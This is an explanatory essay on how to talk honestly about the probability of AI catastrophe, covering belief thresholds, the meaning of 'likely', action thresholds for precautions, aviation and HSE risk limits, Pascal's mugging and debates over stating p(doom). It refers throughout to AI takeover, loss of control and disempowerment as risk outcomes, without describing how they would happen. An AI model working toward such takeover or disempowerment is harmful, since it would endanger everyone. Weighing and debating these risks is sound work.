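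Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre held that flat statements are different, and require close to complete confidence. Mandelkern and Dorst disagree, arguing that people make flat statements on weak evidence all the time. Liam's friend John is bringing takeaway, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance he'll choose Indian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", and nobody finds this strange. Similarly, a host with 98 acceptances says 98 guests are coming. If each guest independently has a 1% chance of not turning up, the host has only about a 37% chance of being right.

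They also point to the way we ask for statements. The usual question is "What do you think will happen in the race?", and "Joe will win" is a perfectly good reply. If we asked people what they were certain of about an election, we would mostly learn that it will take place. We report statements accordingly. After hearing that John will bring Indian, we can tell others that Liam thinks so, but we would be going too far if we told them that Liam is certain. (A headline writer who turns "AI will kill us" into "expert certain that AI will kill us" makes this mistake.)

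This leaves the main evidence for the knowledge norm, which is that "The shop is open, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds just as bad. If we judged the standard for making statements by how odd such sentences sound, we could state only what we would bet our lives on, and hardly anyone believes that. They tentatively suggest that a speaker has to act as if she were certain while making a statement, but can admit her doubts before or afterwards. A quiz contestant who has just said that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began can still answer "The war started in 1760", and then add that it was only a guess. They concede that they don't know why such a rule would exist.

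### The best guess depends on the question

A 25% credence is enough in Claire's case, which may seem strange, since nobody with a 25% credence in rain would say "I think it will rain". In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín treats thinking as a kind of guessing, where what you think about a question is whatever follows from your best guess at the answer. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) try to work out what makes a guess good.

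Their main example is a student choosing between four law schools, with a 38% chance of picking Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a good guess about where he'll go, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a peculiar guess, although at 62% it is much more likely to be true than "Yale". "Yale or NYU" is also bad, because it includes an unlikely school and leaves out two likelier ones. Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between being right and being specific. They score a guess p with the formula

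value of p = P(p) × Jʳ

where r is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out, and J is a number, at least 1, that measures how much the guesser cares about being specific. If J is 1, only the probability counts, and the best guess is that the student will go to one of the four schools, which is certain and useless.

The same formula works for Nadia, who gives 40% to extinction, 25% to disempowerment and 35% to a good outcome. Naming one outcome rules out two of the three possible answers, and naming two rules out one. With J = 8, which makes the arithmetic easiest, the formula multiplies the probability by 4 for a guess of one outcome and by 2 for a guess of two.

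| Guess about how AI will turn out | Probability | Value when J = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% | 1.6 |
| Extinction or a good outcome | 75% | 1.5 |
| A good outcome | 35% | 1.4 |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 65% | 1.3 |
| Disempowerment or a good outcome | 60% | 1.2 |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 1.0 |
| One of the three | 100% | 1.0 |

Extinction is her best guess. If she cared less about being specific, with J below about 6.6, she should say "extinction or a good outcome", and below about 2.4 she should decline to choose. But if she names a single outcome, it should be extinction, whatever the value of J.

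Now suppose someone asks her whether AI will kill everyone, yes or no. Each answer rules out one of two possibilities, so they are equally specific and the likelier one is better whatever J is. Her best answer is therefore "no", at 60%. If the question is instead whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which covers both extinction and disempowerment, her best answer is "yes", at 65%. Without changing her credences, she can honestly say in reply to three different questions that she thinks AI will kill us all, that she doesn't think it will, and that she thinks it will ruin our future.

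This solves her problem with the three-ticket lottery, because her answers to any one question follow from a single guess. But it also lets whoever frames the question largely determine which outcome is the best guess. If we divide extinction into extinction by engineered disease (22%) and extinction by other means (18%), the best guess becomes a good outcome, at 35%. Extinction could be someone's best guess even at 8%, if there were enough alternatives that each was less likely than that.

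Some experimental evidence supports the trade-off. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a study in which Quillien, Neil Bramley and Chris Lucas showed people boxes of twelve coloured balls and asked them to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. People could name one or more of the four colours. When the colours were equally common, almost everyone named all four, and when nine balls shared a colour, most people named only that one. With a split of six, three, two and one, about half named one colour and half named two.

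Dorst and Mandelkern's theory fits these results well, but it wrongly predicts that most people would name two colours for a box split five, three, three and one. People mostly named one or three, presumably because they had no reason to pick one of the two equally common colours over the other. A rival theory from Quillien and his colleagues, on which a guess conveys a rough picture of the whole distribution, gets this case right. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, keeps the idea of a trade-off but argues that Dorst and Mandelkern's version breaks some plausible constraints on good guesses. Nadia's answers don't depend on these details, because they require only that the most probable of equally specific answers is the best.

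### What "likely" means

Nadia might weaken her claim to "AI will likely kill us all". If she puts the probability at 40%, whether she may say even this depends on what "likely" means, which is debated.

"Likely" behaves like "tall". Things can be very likely, or more likely than other things, just as people can be very tall or taller than other people. Someone is tall if their height exceeds a standard that depends on who they are being compared with, so a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. The philosopher Seth Yalcin and the linguist Daniel Lassiter proposed that "likely" works similarly, with probability in place of height. In *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure*, Lassiter puts "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" on a single scale, which he identifies with ordinary numerical probability.

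The linguist Angelika Kratzer's older theory ranked possibilities without using numbers, and Nadia's case shows a problem with it. Nadia considers extinction at least as likely as disempowerment, and at least as likely as a good outcome. The standard version of the theory then implies that extinction is at least as likely as "disempowerment or a good outcome". That is wrong, because extinction has a 40% chance and the alternative has 60%. The inference is invalid if likelihood is numerical probability.

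The scale doesn't settle where "likely" begins. The simplest proposal is 50%, so that "likely" means "more likely than not". A lower threshold would allow both halves of "it's likely that AI will kill us and it's likely that it won't" to be true, yet the sentence sounds like a contradiction. The other proposal is that the threshold moves with the alternatives people have in mind. One reason to think so, given in *Talking about probability* (2015), is that people's willingness to call an outcome likely varies with the number of rival outcomes. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a five-way election in which Joe has a 45% chance of winning and his nearest rival has 25%. They find it natural to answer "Probably Joe" when someone asks who will win.

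The movable threshold seems to account for more of the evidence. It can even explain the apparent contradiction, because mentioning the possibility that AI won't kill us creates a yes-or-no question, and only one of the two answers can have a probability above half. If so, Nadia can defend saying "AI will likely kill us all" when she is comparing three outcomes, but not when someone asks her whether AI will kill us. Many readers will assume she means more than 50% in either case. Anyone who does mean that can avoid the problem by writing "more likely than not".

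### "I think AI will kill us" and "AI will kill us"

Defenders of a stronger norm reply that, in the examples about lotteries and takeaways, both people know that nobody can know the answer, so the listener understands that she is hearing a prediction or a guess. They say the question "What do you think?" already serves as the hedge. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that if "Joe will win" were short for "I think Joe will win", the speaker could add "but I don't know" in the same breath, and she can't. This is a good answer to the claim that the sentence contains a silent "I think". It is a much weaker answer to the simpler point that a listener who never heard the question has no reason to take the statement as a guess.

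*A Puzzle About Weak Belief* argues that the low bar faces a different problem, an intractable one involving beliefs in conditionals. That could matter here, since so many claims about AI begin with "if".

The two sides disagree less about claims of doom, though, than one might expect. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that some settings call for much more confidence than others, and that a witness under oath shouldn't just say whatever she thinks. They also discuss someone who urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open. If you aren't sure, you can say "I think it's open", but you shouldn't say "It's open". On their account, saying "I think" lets the listener know that you don't know, whereas if you just say "It's open", you might know, and the person with the cheque needs to know whether you do. Someone deciding how much to worry about AI also needs to know whether a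 person who predicts doom knows it or only thinks it.

So the woman at 57% can say "I think AI will kill us" in answer to either an open-ended or a yes-or-no question. Nadia, at 40%, can say it only in answer to the open-ended question of how she thinks things will turn out. Either woman might say "AI will kill us" to a friend over dinner, when she and the friend are speculating and the friend can ask how sure she is. She might not say it in a headline, because readers can't ask.

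Even on this view, the woman at 57% may not be entitled to say "I think we're doomed". A belief threshold determines how confident she must be in a statement, but doesn't change what the statement means. Suppose that 40 of her 57 percentage points come from futures in which governments could have stopped the technology and didn't. Those futures aren't inevitable, so she is only 17% confident that humanity is doomed in the dictionary sense. If someone asks her whether we are doomed, her honest answer is that she doesn't think so.

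## The view that a small chance is enough when everything is at stake

Ruth thinks there is an 8% chance that AI will kill everyone within thirty years. She can't say that humanity is doomed in the dictionary sense, and if someone asked her whether AI will kill us, she would have to say no. Yet she has left a well-paid job to work on AI safety, and she tells people that AI is horribly dangerous. Some of them ask why she is so worried, since by her own estimate we will most likely be fine.

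Her defence is that she is giving a warning. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 3% chance that a school's roof will collapse this winter. The engineer will tell the head teacher that the roof is dangerous and that the building should close, and nobody will accuse her of exaggerating. If the roof is still up in April, she would have been wrong to say "the roof will fall", but she wasn't wrong to call it dangerous, because she meant only that the risk was too high to let children sit under it.

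On this view, we should judge a claim of danger by whether the risk is tolerable, and a tolerable risk of losing everything has to be very small. How small depends partly on what we would have to give up to reduce it. Ruth is then a doomer only in the broadest sense, which covers anyone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

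Write p for the probability of a disaster if nobody takes a certain precaution, L for the loss if the disaster happens, C for the cost of the precaution, and e for the fraction of the risk that it removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C for certain and still face the rest of the risk, so the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. The precaution is the better choice if

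C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost. Suppose L, everything that people would lose, is 100. If a precaution costs 1 and removes a quarter of the risk, its threshold is 1 / (0.25 × 100), or 4%. Ruth, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 8%, should want the precaution, and someone who puts it at 3% should not.

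Each precaution has its own threshold, so there is no single probability at which AI becomes worth worrying about. The costs and effects in the table below are invented, and each row shows a precaution taken on its own.

| Precaution | Cost (C) | Share of the risk removed (e) | Action threshold when L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| A short pause in development | 1 | 25% | 4% |
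| A ban lasting decades | 20 | 80% | 25% |

Most people who worry about AI reason in roughly this way, whether or not they do the arithmetic. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that extinction is unlikely soon and that the risk isn't high or imminent enough to justify bombing data centres. He also thinks nobody has a solid argument that the probability is zero, and he wants precautions now. These views are consistent, because a risk can be high enough to justify precautions but too low to justify bombing.

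Much of the disagreement about AI policy concerns C and e. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Someone who expects AI to end nearly all of those deaths could say that a year's delay would lose 0.75% of the lives now at stake, which is close to the cost of the pause in the table. That assumption is extreme, but a more modest one still implies that delay would lose many lives. Others think that a pause in one country would hand the lead to less careful developers elsewhere. If they are right, e is negative, and the pause is a mistake however high the probability of disaster.

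The probability p also has to be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that governments will regulate AI strictly, and gives a 1% chance of extinction if they do and 21% if they don't. Her overall figure is 3% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21%). A minister who hears "3%" and decides against strict regulation has made a serious mistake, because she puts the risk without it at 21%. A reader of the political writer Hanania makes this point against using optimistic forecasts to argue for doing nothing, since some optimists may be assuming that somebody else will act.

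Aryeh Englander, who was writing a doctoral thesis on estimating such risks, recommends a five-step procedure in *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*. People should first work out, at least roughly, the probabilities at which they would act differently. They should then look for a plausible range for p(doom), using expert opinion, models and any other data. If none of those thresholds falls within the range, they can stop, because a better estimate wouldn't change what they do. Otherwise they should ask whether more analysis is worth the time and money. If it is, they should break the problem into smaller questions and repeat the process for each.

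In Englander's example, if people would make the same choices at any probability between 0.1 and 0.9, they have no reason to argue about where in that range it falls. Hanania reports a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the quartiles for the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%. If the only proposal had a threshold of 0.5%, even the 1% estimate would support it. The same range doesn't settle whether the pause in the table is justified, so refining the estimate would be worthwhile.

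Setting the thresholds first also prevents people from adjusting what they call tolerable to suit the estimate they get. But Englander concedes that he doesn't have a good method for setting them, and that doing so is much harder than explaining why they matter. Safety regulators have been working on this problem for decades.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

In September 2026, when estimates of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe became front-page news, Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe.

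The rules for aircraft are indeed far stricter than that. US law requires that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration explains that engineers commonly take this to mean about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. For one type of failure on a ten-hour flight, that is one in 100 million. The agency allows less serious failures to be more common:

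| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The law itself uses the words, and the numbers are guidance. The words would mislead a passenger, because the FAA calls a failure "probable" if it expects it to happen at least once in the life of each aircraft, which can mean one chance in 100,000 in any given hour. Avalanche forecasters, similarly, may call a slide "likely" at odds well below even.

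It is hard to compare a probability per flight hour with a probability of extinction per decade. British guidance allows a more direct comparison because it gives limits per person per year. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 2001, divides risks into three regions. For a member of the public, a chance of death of 1 in 10,000 or more a year is unacceptable whatever the benefits, outside exceptional cases. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is small enough that regulators would not usually ask for further action. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

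Anthropic's Evan Hubinger regards a 10% chance of extinction within a decade as an underestimate. Spread evenly, a 10% chance gives each person about a 1% chance of death a year, roughly a hundred times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. Even a 1% chance per decade would be ten times the limit. The limit for workers is more lenient, at 1 in 1,000, and HSE explains that the public gets more protection because the risk is imposed on it. The risk from superintelligence is also imposed on most people, who have not been asked whether they want it.

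HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE considers a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Scaled in proportion to deaths, the limit for eight billion would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No one could show that a technology met that limit, and the risk from asteroids probably exceeds it. HSE restricts the guideline to industrial sites, which seems wise. The guideline supports the idea that worse outcomes should be rarer, but it doesn't establish how low the limit for extinction should be.

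The American nuclear regulator's numbers are also less binding than they look. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance a year of releasing a large amount of radioactive material, according to its history of those numbers, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The commission offered this as a guideline for its staff to examine, and in 1990 it decided that estimates of reactor risk were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

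The best objection to the comparison rests on this uncertainty. Engineers estimate the risk of a failed valve from the records of thousands of valves. Hubinger's 10% is an opinion about something that has never happened, so it is odd to compare the two figures as if both were measurements.

Someone who likes the comparison can reply that uncertainty counts against the manufacturer. A company that wants to sell a new airliner has to give the FAA convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure won't happen in service, and its critics don't have to prove a 10% chance of a crash. If the company's own engineers gave estimates ranging from 1% to 50% and said they had no reliable way to narrow them, the FAA would not dismiss the numbers as subjective and certify the aircraft.

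A critic might answer that nobody could have met this standard in 1910. Early aircraft killed many of their pilots, and aviation became safe because people flew anyway and learned from the crashes. That is true, but the pilots were volunteers, most people stayed on the ground, and there were people left to learn from each crash, as there would not be if an AI killed everyone.

Axios's other comparison, with drugs, works less well. Doctors do give treatments with a 10% chance of killing the patient if the untreated disease is more likely to. An optimist about AI may see humanity as the patient, with old age, cancer and perhaps war as the disease. Whether 10% is tolerable then depends on how bad the future would be without superintelligence, and on whether anyone could build it more safely by waiting. Doctors would ask for the patient's consent first, and very few would give a drug this dangerous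 to someone who could expect to live for forty years if a safer version might be ready in ten.

AI has no equivalent number. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI systems. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the thresholds in use for advanced AI are mostly levels of capability, such as being able to help with a weapon, which are used as proxies for the probability and severity of harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this gap has let promoters of AI replace the question "How safe is safe enough?" with the argument that a rival might build it first. So when Ruth says that the risk from AI is intolerable, she is applying a standard that society accepts for other technologies but hasn't yet adopted for AI.

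### Who should decide that the evidence is strong enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments when they decide which hypotheses to accept. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

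This gives Ruth a good answer to people who say that, by her own account, we will most likely be fine. "AI won't kill us" is like the claim about the drug. If a precaution has an action threshold of 4%, people should be at least 96% sure that disaster won't happen before they forgo it, and Ruth is only 92% sure. She thinks the statement is probably true, but she refuses to base our actions on it.

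Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses, but should say how probable they are and leave the decision to the people who have to act. One of his reasons was that a single hypothesis can matter to many decisions. A 99% chance that a batch of vaccine contains no live virus might be high enough for use in laboratory animals but far too low for use in children. If the laboratory just "accepts" that the batch is clean, it leaves unclear which of these uses it has accepted it for.

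Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has also accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 99%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey denied this, because having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a statement about it. A person can be 8% confident in something without first investigating and deciding how confident she is.

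Jeffrey's advice seems right for most public statements about AI. People disagree about what we would lose by pausing, how well a pause would work and how much risk they are willing to run. If Ruth says only that AI is intolerably dangerous, her listeners can't tell whether she thinks catastrophe is probable or would object even to a 0.1% chance. If she says "I think there's an 8% chance that it kills everyone, and we shouldn't accept that", they can agree with her estimate and still argue about whether the risk is acceptable.

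But a probability alone isn't always enough. The head teacher who hears "3%" may not know that engineers consider this an appalling figure for a roof, so the engineer has to act as an adviser as well as a forecaster and say that the building should close. She also had to decide that the roof was worth mentioning, since she could have assigned probabilities to many other accidents. Anyone who gives a warning has to make some of the judgments that Jeffrey wanted to leave to other people.

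### Whether high stakes lower the bar for "we are doomed"

Rudner's argument might seem to justify a bolder statement from Ruth. If the amount of evidence we need depends on how serious a mistake would be, and wrongly ignoring the danger could mean losing everything, perhaps an 8% chance is enough to say "AI will kill us" or even "we are doomed".

High stakes can justify acting on a small chance of disaster, but they don't justify saying that the disaster will happen. Accepting a hypothesis, in Rudner's sense, is close to deciding to act on it, and the probability needed to act falls as the stakes rise. An engineer who sees a 3% chance that a school's roof will fall is right to say "close the school". She isn't entitled to say "the roof is going to fall", because if someone asked her whether it would, she would answer "probably not".

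Some philosophers think that what people know depends on practical stakes as well as evidence, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who have defended it since 2002, give the example of a train from Boston. You are going to Providence for a relaxing weekend, and a man on the platform mentions that the train makes all the small stops, including Foxboro. You don't much care, and it seems natural to say that you know the train stops there. But if your career depended on getting to Foxboro as soon as possible, you would need to check, even though your evidence would be the same casual remark from a stranger. Fantl and McGrath conclude that in the second case you don't know that the train stops there. Roughly, they hold that you know something only if you know it well enough to act on it.

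High stakes therefore usually make it harder to know things. For example, a medical student might be someone who would leave university and spend his savings if he concluded that the world is ending. Treating "we are doomed" as true would be a disastrous mistake for him if it were false, so he needs more evidence for it than someone chatting in a bar. If the stakes affect how much evidence the claim needs, they increase it.

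They also raise the standard for claiming "we'll be fine", which is more useful to Ruth. Suppose a government minister is 97% confident that a new AI system won't kill anyone. We might let her say she knows the system is safe if little depended on it, but Fantl and McGrath would say she doesn't know this when an error would kill everyone. So a few percent chance of catastrophe supports the claim "nobody knows that this is safe", which is a serious criticism of anyone about to switch the system on.

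Many philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment. They would say that you know about Foxboro in both versions of the story and just have a good reason to double-check in one of them. But this disagreement doesn't affect Ruth's case, because neither side says that high stakes make it easier to know that a disaster will happen.

Shouted warnings may be an exception. A father who sees his toddler lift a bottle of cleaning fluid might shout "You'll die!" even if most children who drink it recover. Nobody would accuse him of lying, since everyone understands that he means "Put that down!" This excuse is weaker when the speaker has time to explain. Someone who writes "AI will kill us all" in a newspaper article has time to say how sure she is, and her readers are trying to decide what to believe as well as what to do.

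### Two to five percent

Many people suspect a mistake when an argument draws such large conclusions from a credence of only a few percent. They have in mind a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is at most one in a quadrillion, so the mugger raises the reward until the expected gain is greater than the value of the wallet. If we multiply probabilities by stakes and set no limit on the stakes, anyone can take our money by promising a large enough reward.

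Some arguments about the distant future do look like this, holding that even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than anything else we could do because 10³⁵ people might one day exist. A commenter on King's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum writes that many people dismissed such reasoning as mathematical blackmail, and that the case for worrying about AI became more persuasive when its supporters began stressing that the probability is not minuscule.

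Defenders of acting on a 2–5% chance of catastrophe argue that it is comparable to ordinary risks. A 2% chance is about the chance of drawing one particular card from a pack. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely, and a surgeon would always warn a patient about a 2% chance of dying. The argument also works without astronomical stakes. If only people alive today count, a 3% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 240 million lives. A precaution that removed a quarter of the risk would save 60 million of them on average, and would be worth taking if it meant giving up no more than 0.75% of what we stand to lose.

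This defence succeeds if the 3% is a real estimate, which critics deny. People often say "a few percent" about anything they can't rule out, and they may not have considered whether they mean 3% or 0.003%. Another commenter on King's essay notes that estimates of doom tended to rise after the argument from 10³⁵ people fell out of favour, and suggests that a sceptic may reasonably suspect blackmail in a new form. Insurers and gamblers lose money if their odds are wrong, whereas the people who think we underestimate doom don't expect to be around if they are right, and they are asking for resources now.

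Motives can be a reason to discount an estimate, but this one would need a very large discount to become negligible. Suppose Ruth's brother thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.003%. His own estimate should then be the average, about 1.5%, which is still half the higher figure. To bring it down to 0.03%, he would have to be 99% sure that the higher figure is wrong. Few people can claim to know enough about the subject to be that sure, least of all those who say that nobody can estimate the risk.

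The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments have to choose among speculative dangers. They accept that it may be too late to act on an existential risk by the time there is concrete evidence of it, but they point out that governments don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion either. The two cases differ because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and no comparable effort makes an alien invasion more likely. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that passing its own threshold isn't enough to justify a precaution, because money and political attention are limited. If a pandemic treaty would remove more risk for the same money and attention, it should come first.

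Pascal's mugging can also arise when e is tiny. A 3% risk may be substantial for humanity, but one donor or researcher can remove perhaps a billionth of it. Like Pascal, she then has a tiny chance of making an enormous difference. Voters are in a similar position, yet few people think of voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. This is partly because a voter, unlike Pascal, belongs to a large group whose combined effect is not small and has some idea which way her vote will push. A donor also belongs to such a group if enough others are giving, but she may well have no idea whether her donation will lower the risk or raise it.

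Defenders of a low bar can also claim too much. After the September 11 attacks, US vice president Dick Cheney reportedly held that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. People sometimes say the same about AI. But the most a precaution is worth is proportional to the chance of disaster. If a precaution would remove a quarter of the risk of losing 100 units of value, it is worth up to 25 units when the disaster is otherwise certain and up to 0.25 when its chance is 1%. Someone who treats 1% as a certainty may spend a hundred times too much, even before counting the damage from repeated false alarms.

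Another of Hanania's readers claims, more moderately, that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case we should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. He is right if we apply a fixed limit like HSE's. Over thirty years, 2% gives each person a risk of about 1 in 1,500 a year, so both figures are well into the unacceptable region. If we weigh costs against benefits instead, 17% justifies spending eight and a half times as much as 2%, and in the table above it would justify the pause while 2% would not. HSE uses both methods, limiting the risk anyone may impose on others and weighing costs against benefits below that limit. Much of the argument over whether a few percent is "enough" is between people who have different methods in mind.

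### What "high risk" means

Paul Christiano opened his Toronto lectures in November 2026 by claiming that there was a "high risk" of takeover within three years. According to the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin, he called this his most important sentence and then explained why it contained no number. He said he had no quantitative model of a takeover and no class of similar events that would show whether the chance was 10% or 50%, so any figure would express somebody's subjective opinion.

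Listeners had to guess what he meant by "high risk", because "risk" has two common meanings. It can mean just the chance that something bad happens, so a high risk of rain at a wedding is a high chance of rain. In safety engineering, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains, it combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. We would not call a 15% chance of rain a high risk, but we would certainly call an operation high-risk if it killed 15% of patients.

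The 15% in the example was Christiano's own estimate, two months earlier, of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years. If he still believed this in November, he thought there was an 85% chance that it wouldn't happen in the next three years, and a listener who took "high risk" to mean "more likely than not" would have misunderstood him badly. By HSE's standard, though, "high" is an understatement. A 15% chance over three years is more than 5% a year, and even if only half of all takeovers killed everyone, the risk would be over 250 times HSE's limit for a member of the public.

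He may also have become more worried. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two-thirds in those two months, though he had low confidence in the data.

One of his remarks in the opening lecture allows a rough calculation. He said that for most people in the room, the most likely cause of their death was an AI accident. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, more than anything else. For an AI accident to overtake it, the chance p of dying in one must be greater than a quarter of the remaining probability:

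p > 0.25 × (1 − p)

so p has to be more than 20%. This covers the rest of the listeners' lives rather than three years, and it concerns death rather than takeover. It also doesn't require that any of them will probably die this way, since the most likely of many causes can be well below 50%. But it tells them more about what Christiano believes than the word "high" does.

His other phrases have the same ambiguity. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "a pretty severe risk" within six to 12 months. "Severe" normally describes how bad something is, so a severe risk could be a small chance of something terrible. In the lectures he also spoke of a "material" risk over a similar period. Accountants and lawyers call a fact material if it is important enough to affect someone's decision. "Material" describes a small chance of losing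 everything more accurately than "high" does, because it prompts listeners to ask which decision the risk should change.

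## The dispute over stating a number

Christiano had published percentages in September, so his Toronto audience might have expected a number in November. He gave none because he thought any figure would be only an opinion. Many people who worry about AI would have given one anyway, since "high risk" is also an opinion and is less precise than a number. Others, including some who are more worried than he is, think he was right to leave it out.

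### What a number reveals

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views on AI techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who repeat the story in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, they might have taken her for an ally without learning that she thought doom nearly as likely as rolling a six on a die.

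They instead conclude from the story that people interpret the same number so differently that stating it achieves little. They have a point. Listeners could learn from the 15% what Khan expected, but not how much risk she was willing to accept, and "optimistic" was partly about that.

Liron Shapira asks the guests on his podcast, *Doom Debates*, for their p(doom). He concedes that arguing over whether the right answer is 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either dispute the question or give a figure such as 0.1%. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark's answer was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and Shapira thinks this gap explains most of their disagreement about policy. He reckons that the question yields about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer, and that this is the bit a listener needs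 first. (The explanation could also run the other way, if people who dislike regulation settle on low numbers because of it.)

Asking for a number also reveals beliefs that people don't volunteer. Some researchers expect their children to die in an AI catastrophe but say so only when asked for one. They seem cheerful in company, and if asked about the risk in general terms, they call it "high", which is also what a climate scientist says about climate change.

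People can also check numbers against each other. Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 15% chance of extinction through an AI takeover has made a mistake, which she can find and fix. If she had written "a high risk of takeover and a serious risk of extinction", the same mistake could go unnoticed for years. Numbers also make it easier to see when someone's view changes. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, mostly to learn when expectations change. If a forecaster's estimate of AI risk goes from 4% to 10%, people can ask her what happened, but they wouldn't know to ask if she had called the risk "high" both times.

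### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026, when talk of p(doom) had reached far more people. They oppose governments acting on probabilities of extinction, a narrower objection than their critics often suppose. They don't mind if academics or companies forecast extinction, and they accept that a person can in principle assign a probability to a unique event. Narayanan even co-wrote Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which describes a project that collects monthly AI forecasts from 339 experts.

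Narayanan and Kapoor start with the authority that a percentage seems to have. Most of the percentages we meet, such as the chance of rain, come from tested methods, so we tend to trust a risk more when it has a number attached. But if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe it without evidence. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that "a forecaster said 10%" is not one unless the forecaster can explain the 10%. They think there are only three ways to do so.

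One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who are the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique, could also be classed as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. For AI, people have tried reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it. Counting the people AI has killed so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons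 that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such a count would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only from the AI we have now.

A probability can also be deduced from a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a man that night at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and the only uncertainty is which bust contains it. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, they know how the frequency falls as the size increases, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with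 the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control it.

The only remaining basis for a number is the forecaster's own judgment, which she might ask us to trust because she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can have a relevant track record.

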